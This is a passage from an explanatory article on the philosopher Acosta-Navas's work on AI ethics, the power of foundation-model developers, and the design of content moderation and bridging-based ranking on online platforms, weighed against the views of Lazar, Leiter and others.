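The linguist Emily Bender had objected to the framing in July 2023, in a post titled "Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical". A schism is a split in something that was once whole. The paper's history largely supports Bender, since it traces the two communities to different disciplines and notes that in many cases they have hardly interacted. Other critics reject the idea of bridging the divide, or the suggestion that there is value on "both sides", since compromising with a side that is mostly wrong would be a mistake.

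Bristow and colleagues acknowledge these critics but believe they are a minority. They say many people would support shared work in return for reasonable concessions, such as Alignment admitting that talk of extinction benefits technology companies. This answer is weak, because the number of people who hold an objection does not affect whether it is correct. Readers also cannot weigh the criticism for themselves, because the authors withhold their references to the critics of bridging, partly to protect individuals. A better answer is that two communities that were never united can still have reasons to cooperate on laws they both support, and neither has to think well of the other's theories to do so.

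By 2025 other scholars were describing a different main division in the debate over AI. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, describe one between faith in technology as the cure for society's problems and a scepticism that stresses its unacceptable risks. The pause letter fits neither narrative well, because its supporters share the enthusiasts' belief that AI will be extremely powerful but agree with the sceptics that development should slow down. Under this division, Ethics and Alignment are often on the same side, against people who want to go faster. But Bristow and colleagues wrote in late 2024 that the older quarrel between Ethics and Alignment still affected how far people working on AI could trust one another.

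### Foundations and foundation models

In a chapter of her own, *On Foundations and Foundation Models* (2025), Acosta-Navas dealt more directly with who holds power over AI. The chapter, published in a Routledge handbook on AI and philanthropy, compares charitable foundations with the companies that develop foundation models.

Drawing on political theory, she argues that a large charitable foundation can change many lives while operating outside democratic institutions. It tends to promote its donor's idea of the social good, and the people affected have little way to see how it decides or hold it to account. Developers of foundation models are in a similar position. Their models reflect their values, because designing a model means choosing between values that conflict. For example, a chatbot that answers medical questions freely will help some users and mislead others, and whoever sets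 its level of caution makes that trade-off for all of them. Outsiders cannot easily examine such choices, because the models are complex and regulation is inadequate. Training also costs so much that only a few companies can do it.

Unlike a foundation, which gives money away, a company depends on customers who can leave. But the people affected are often not the customers. An employer that uses a model to screen job applications can switch to another supplier, but a rejected applicant cannot.

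*A New Age of Trillionaire Philanthropy Is Coming. Democracies Should Be Wary* (McKey, 2025) also sets out a defence of foundations, which is that they can serve democracy by paying for things the state neglects, such as treatments for rare diseases, and by backing experiments on long-term problems. This is a reason to allow private giving, but it does not excuse secrecy, since a foundation could fund these treatments and still explain its decisions in public. Stronger forms of accountability are harder to reconcile with this defence, because a foundation that needed public approval for each grant would lose much of its freedom to back unpopular causes.

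Philanthropy and AI have since become more entangled. The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025) reported that in October 2025 ten foundations committed $500 million over five years to reduce wealthy developers' control over AI. By the chapter's reasoning, the foundations are another group of unelected decision-makers, so their opposition may be better than leaving the developers unopposed but is not democratic control. Money is also moving from AI into philanthropy. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* introduces a July 2026 discussion with Rob Reich, the political theorist who spoke for Stanford's Embedded EthiCS programme. It cites an estimate that the new capital could support the equivalent of 100 copies of GiveWell, the charity evaluator. If fortunes made from foundation models go into philanthropic foundations, a few people could hold both kinds of power that Acosta-Navas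 compares.

She considers one remedy, deliberative alignment, which AI companies have used to bring a broad range of values and perspectives into decisions about their models. (OpenAI later gave the same name to an unrelated technique that trains a model to reason about written safety rules.) She argues that it could counteract the anti-democratic tendencies of foundation models and make their development more transparent and accountable, but she also discusses its drawbacks.

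How much public participation can do depends on who chooses the questions and whether the company has to act on the answers. Participants can end a project under PACT, the framework in *Envisioning Communities*, whereas a company that consults the public but keeps the final decision gives up much less control. The AI & Democracy Foundation has developed a framework for evaluating such efforts, *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024), which is also intended to guide organisations that want to make their decisions about AI more legitimate.

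### Social science as a guide

Acosta-Navas returned to a Colombian publication with this subject in July 2025. *Hacia una inteligencia artificial centrada en los seres humanos* ("Towards a human-centred artificial intelligence") (Páez, Gutiérrez and Acosta-Navas, 2025) introduces an issue of the Revista de Estudios Sociales that the three guest-edited. The journal belongs to the Universidad de los Andes, where she took her first degree and where Andrés Páez and Juan David Gutiérrez work.

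Studying how AI changes human life is an obvious job for social scientists, but Páez and colleagues argue that their main job is to guide its development, and that human-centred AI cannot exist without them. The social sciences can supply the concepts, experimental data and experience of working with diverse communities that engineers need. The argument resembles Marx's complaint in the "Theses on Feuerbach" that philosophers had only interpreted the world when the point was to change it, and the introduction includes the "Theses" in its reference list.

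The introduction concentrates on three areas. The first is personal relationships, since AI has changed how people communicate, form an identity and handle disagreement. The second is equality, because models that learn from historical data can reproduce its prejudices. The third is government, including public policy, bureaucracy and the political regime.

According to the Revista de Estudios Sociales' *Índice Cronológico* (2025), one of the issue's five research articles examines the treatment of AI as a security threat and lists existential risk among its keywords. Another discusses how to choose fairness measures for public algorithms. The issue thus includes concerns stereotypically associated with Alignment alongside others associated with Ethics.

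The choice of a fairness measure is a good test of the claim that social science can guide design. A government program that flags benefit claims for possible fraud could flag the same share of claims in every social group, or it could make errors at the same rates in every group. If actual fraud rates differ between the groups, it is mathematically impossible for a useful program to do both. Officials can't settle which to choose by mathematics alone. To choose well, they need fieldwork on what happens to an honest person whose claim the program flags, and on whether some groups find it harder to appeal.

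A government can require the systems it buys or builds to follow a sociologist's advice, which a private developer can ignore. Colombia has plenty of scope to do this, since Gutiérrez and Sarah Muñoz-Cadena had mapped 113 automated decision systems in its public sector by 2023.

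## Free speech, automated moderation and the design of online platforms

The US constitutional right to free speech restrains the government and does not stop Facebook or X from deleting a lawful post. But a few private companies now control much of what the public reads, so the moral reasons for protecting speech may apply to them even where the law does not. According to her Stanford biography, Acosta-Navas spent the fellowship working on how to uphold the principles behind free speech in today's public forum and how platforms could create the conditions for healthy debate.

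Her interest came partly from growing up in Colombia. In *Beyond Moderation*, the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's account of a conference she organised with the philosopher Ting-an Lin, she said that living in a country at war had shown her how the information around people can make violence seem normal or legitimate. She also said that content moderation's power to prevent violence appeared "limited at best and counterproductive at worst", especially alongside engagement optimization, which ranks posts by how likely users are to click, comment on or share them. Panellists suggested that moderation might backfire because users leave strict platforms for lenient ones, and because people who have lost their accounts may unite around being "the censored".

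The conference took place at Stanford on 10 November 2023. Four of the panellists in the programme, Stanford HAI's *Beyond Moderation*, later wrote a paper with her and 22 others. Goldberg, Acosta-Navas and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, drew on a meeting in New York on 3 April 2024 and on input from over 70 civil society experts and technologists. After Beth Goldberg, of Google's Jigsaw unit, the 27 authors appear in alphabetical order, so Acosta-Navas's second place does not indicate a larger share of the work. The paper considers what language models could do for four kinds of system, and what they could do to damage them:

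- Collective dialogue systems let large numbers of people submit short statements and vote on one another's.
- Bridging systems reward content that people who usually disagree both approve of.
- Community moderation lets volunteers within a group set and enforce its rules.
- Proof-of-humanity systems check that a person, rather than a program, is behind an account.

### The Principle of Epistemic Resilience

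Acosta-Navas set out her own theory in an article for the Journal of Business Ethics. Many scholars have argued that free speech is a poor guide for platforms' content policies. Acosta-Navas (2025), in *In Moderation*, replies that one version of the free speech principle does suit platforms that have already committed themselves to free speech. She calls it the Principle of Epistemic Resilience ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). She argues that upholding it requires three measures together:

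- automated removal and demotion of content that threatens to cause serious harm
- changes to the algorithms that optimise for engagement
- changes to affordances, the actions that a platform's design makes possible or easy, such as replying, quoting or sharing

The strategy is meant to create a fertile environment for deliberation, which Acosta-Navas considers crucial to epistemic resilience. Without such a strategy, platforms may "actively undermine the societal value of speech", according to *In Moderation*.

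An invented case illustrates the argument. A platform promises free speech and keeps up every lawful post. A false rumour about a vaccine rises in the feed because angry readers keep replying to it, while a careful correction gets three comments and falls. The company has censored nobody, but its ranking has made readers more likely to believe something false. If it promised free speech because open discussion is good for society, its ranking undermines that purpose.

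The case also shows why removing content is not enough without the other two measures. A filter could delete the rumour, but the same ranking system would promote the next one. *Social Media Is a Threat for Democracy!* (Castelló, Colleoni and colleagues, 2025) likewise traces hate speech, misinformation and polarization to business models that encourage them.

### Justice or expertise instead of free speech?

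In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention*, the philosopher Seth Lazar defends a basic right to express oneself but argues that free speech can be only part of what guides a platform, because it leaves most design choices open. A government can decline to interfere with speech, but a platform has to show posts in some order and give users some set of buttons, and every choice encourages some kinds of communication over others. Lazar compares a platform to an authority that decides which language a community will speak and can rewrite that language at will, and that could not work out which language to choose just from its duty not to silence anyone.

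Lazar proposes a theory of communicative justice that combines individual freedom, equality between people and collective self-government. Posting takes almost no money or effort, so attention is the scarce resource, and dividing a scarce resource among equals is a problem of justice.

Acosta-Navas's measures also include substantial changes to platform design, so she and Lazar could agree on many practical changes. They would differ over a feed that keeps its users well informed but hardly ever shows anyone the posts of a small minority. Epistemic resilience seems to give a reason to object to that feed only if the missing posts would have improved public discussion. Lazar holds that people have an interest in being taken seriously as speakers, whether or not their audience learns anything, so his theory handles this case better. Acosta-Navas's argument requires less prior agreement, though,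 because she holds a company to a promise it has already made.

The legal philosopher Brian Leiter raises the different problem of whether deliberation can do what Acosta-Navas wants from it. In *Free Speech on the Internet*, Leiter (2024) argues that nearly everything people know about the wider world comes from epistemic authorities, whose guidance makes others more likely to believe the truth than they would be on their own. Hardly anyone can check the evidence for evolution or the expansion rate of the universe. Schools and newspapers used to teach people whom to trust, but the internet removed many of those intermediaries.

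If Leiter is right, people who discuss a vaccine politely for a week may still be unable to judge the trial data. A calmer feed might help them discuss which experts to trust, but they would still need a reliable sign of expertise.

Leiter's remedies are mainly legal. People who knowingly or recklessly spread false claims would be liable for the physical injuries they could reasonably have foreseen. When many sources spread the same falsehood, each would pay according to its share of the audience. Leiter would also repeal the American law that shields websites from most such suits over their users' posts. He concedes that distrust of regulators is the strongest argument against such rules, since officials who cannot recognise expertise will not protect it. Similarly, *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*, a Texas Law Review article, points out that requiring platforms to defer to outside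 institutions will not help users who already distrust those institutions.

### What automated removal costs

Acosta-Navas's first measure depends on what counts as serious harm and who decides. Leiter limits harm to physical injury because, in his view, people have stretched the word to cover whatever offends them. This definition is fairly easy to apply, but it leaves out much of what damages public debate. Goldberg and colleagues note that online harassment falls disproportionately on women and marginalised groups and leads some of them to stop taking part. A broader definition would cover such harassment but also give a private company more power over political argument.

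Context makes it harder to separate harmful speech from speech worth protecting. In a country at war, a post that accuses a named neighbour of helping an armed group could get the neighbour killed. The same words could also be a victim's testimony, the kind of speech that Acosta-Navas's early work sought to protect.

*Who Checks the Fact Checkers*, a philosophy paper on AI and misinformation, warns that handing the decision to experts or software risks overconfidence in fallible authorities, but finds the same fault in relying on free speech alone. It recommends supporting public discussion with knowledge intermediaries, similar to those Leiter thinks the internet destroyed.

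Automated filters also make mistakes. Suppose users write ten million posts a day and one in a thousand threatens serious harm. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the harmful posts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will remove 9,500 harmful posts and 99,900 harmless ones. About nine removals in ten are mistakes, even though the filter is right about 99 per cent of all posts. The company can set the filter to remove only the clearest cases, but more harmful posts will get through.

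Goldberg and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT 3.5 did worse than a coin toss at moderating Reddit communities whose posts took expertise and context to judge. That model is several generations old, so the result is a poor guide to the accuracy of current ones. But better models would not remove every objection. Tami Kim's research, summarised in the Journal of Consumer Research's *When Is Digital Censorship Permissible?*, found that users expect moderators to consider what a speaker intended, as people do in conversation. A post may not contain enough evidence for anyone to tell what the speaker intended. The philosopher Michael Barnes argues, in a paper announced in MINT Lab's *New Publication*, that better AI is an inadequate answer to online radicalisation for social as well as technical reasons.

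Users may never find out that a platform has demoted their posts, and so cannot appeal, although demotion seems a milder option for doubtful cases because the post stays up. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (Blog of the APA, 2025) argues that secret moderation is objectionable even if it wrongs no individual user, because it keeps citizens from doing their part to build a just digital public sphere. This is an awkward problem for a strategy meant to improve deliberation, but a platform could reduce it by telling people when it demotes their posts and why.

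### Ranking by agreement across groups

The second measure raises the question of what should replace engagement. Bridging systems are one answer, and a small example shows how they differ from ordinary ranking. Two groups of users, A and B, usually disagree, and A is three times as large. Both see post X, which attacks group B, and post Y, which suggests a compromise:

| | Approval in A | Approval in B | Approval overall | A × B |
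|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post X | 90% | 10% | 70% | 0.09 |
| Post Y | 60% | 55% | 59% | 0.33 |

If X draws more comments, engagement ranking puts it first. A simple vote also puts X first, because A is the larger group. Multiplying the two groups' approval rates gives the chance that a random member of A and a random member of B would both approve, and Y scores much higher on that measure.

Community Notes, the system on X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts, infers the division between users from their ratings instead of starting with two labelled groups. The software places each user and each note on the single axis that best explains who disagrees with whom. A note gets credit for the approval that the axis can't explain, so a high rating from a user whose side it suits adds little. X displays the note only if that credit is high enough. Goldberg and colleagues report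 that this method selects notes that readers find more persuasive and more widely helpful, and that it beats both average ratings and supermajority votes. Because the method uses only one axis, it can miss a serious conflict that doesn't follow the main division.

Meta tried something similar with Facebook comments. It used a model that represents each user's social network and past activity as a list of numbers, then favoured comments that drew positive reactions from users whose numbers differed widely. Goldberg and colleagues report that, in internal experiments, this reduced polarizing content, views of bullying comments and violations of Facebook's rules, and that Meta added the signal to its comment ranking in 2021. The changes also raised comment views by 0.69 per cent, a significant gain for a platform of that size.

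This is encouraging evidence for Acosta-Navas's second measure, because it suggests that a company can make ranking less divisive without losing its audience. But it covers only comments, not the whole feed, and Meta judged success mostly by its own measures of quality rather than by whether users came to understand or trust their opponents better. Goldberg and colleagues warn that ranking changes rarely shift broad attitudes, because so much else in people's lives influences them. They suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether someone has had a bad experience on the platform in the past week.

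A platform can also score the text of a post and ignore who likes it. Jigsaw's Perspective software rates comments for qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoned argument. This needs no data about users, which helps privacy, but people can game it by writing cruel remarks in a curious tone. (Seven of the paper's 27 authors had Google affiliations, so its favourable account of a Google tool is not an outsider's.)

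The most serious objection to bridging is that it can rank dissent low. Suppose a third post, Z, reports real discrimination against group B, and 95 per cent of B approve but only 5 per cent of A. It scores 0.05, lower than the post attacking B. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that bridging may conflict with the disagreement and protest a democracy needs, and may favour bland posts. They recommend openness about the method and a variety of ranking signals. That would help, but a platform would still have to decide how much weight to give a complaint that most users do not want to see.

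In September 2025, Acosta-Navas discussed bridging systems in the Colombian news outlet La Silla Vacía. According to Loyola University Chicago, she discussed them as an important step toward countering technology's effects on democracies.

### Changing what users can do

Polis, a collective dialogue system, is an example of the third measure, changing affordances. Its co-founder Colin Megill gave the keynote at the Stanford conference. A participant writes a statement of up to 140 characters, and others can agree, disagree or pass, but they can't reply directly. The software then groups people who vote alike and can identify statements with support across the groups. Some Polis exercises have drawn tens of thousands of participants and millions of votes.

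Removing the reply button makes it harder to start a fight, but also to ask someone for a reason. Goldberg and colleagues distinguish a detailed snapshot of opinion from deliberation, in which people exchange arguments and justifications. Acosta-Navas wants platforms to foster deliberation, but a design without a reply button can supply only part of it.

Language models could make such exercises cheaper by translating statements, helping organisers write neutral questions and summarising the results. They could also estimate how participants would have voted on statements they never saw, which is useful when there are thousands of statements. But a model may invent things or misrepresent minority opinions, and people may reasonably feel that a predicted vote has replaced their own. Goldberg and colleagues want organisers to disclose such predictions and set up an independent body to hear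 complaints about the summaries.

Community moderation lets groups, rather than the platform, make the rules. A group for disabled people may ban unsolicited advice, for example, though that would be an absurd rule for a whole platform. This partly answers the question of who defines harm, at least for harms that depend on local norms. Community moderation works badly when the community itself is the problem, as when a racist group expels members who object to its racism.

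AI tools can help volunteers write filters, sort appeals and suggest that users rephrase a post before sending it, though the suggestions may favour the styles of language that the models handle best. Volunteers also need support from platform companies. In 2023 Reddit ended free access to the interface that many outside moderation tools relied on, and replaced moderators who kept large communities closed in protest. Goldberg and colleagues recommend paying moderators or otherwise investing in them.

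All these systems are vulnerable to fake accounts. In the earlier example, suppose group B has 1,000 members, 100 of whom approve of post X. If 500 bots pose as members of B, approve of X and ignore Y, approval of X in B rises from 10 to 40 per cent. X's bridging score rises to 0.36, overtaking Y's. Puzzles that ask users to pick out traffic lights no longer prevent this. Goldberg and colleagues cite research that found no observable difference between people and AI in solving them.

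One alternative is a personhood credential, issued by a government or another trusted body, that lets people prove they are human without revealing who they are. It must not shut out people who lack documents or cannot use a scanner, and no single issuer should control who gets to speak. The credential does not stop real people from spreading lies.

### Platforms that never promised free speech

The Principle of Epistemic Resilience is for platforms that have committed themselves to free speech, so a company might try to avoid it by making no such commitment. That company would still be subject to the duty Jeffrey Howard defends in *The Ethics of Social Media* (2024), which is to protect people from harm when the burden of doing so is reasonable. This duty would require a knitting forum to remove a credible call to violence, whatever the forum's policy on speech. It gives weaker support to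 redesigning a feed for better deliberation, since a feed that leaves users slightly worse informed may not harm anyone in particular.

A company that does promise free speech, but means only that it will leave lawful posts up, is a harder case. It could say that it never agreed to a principle about deliberation. If it values leaving posts up because open discussion benefits society, its ranking and design matter as well, and Acosta-Navas's argument applies. But it could consistently hold that speakers have a right to speak whatever the effect on everyone else. The case against its feed would then have to rest on Howard's duty to prevent harm or Lazar's theory of justice.
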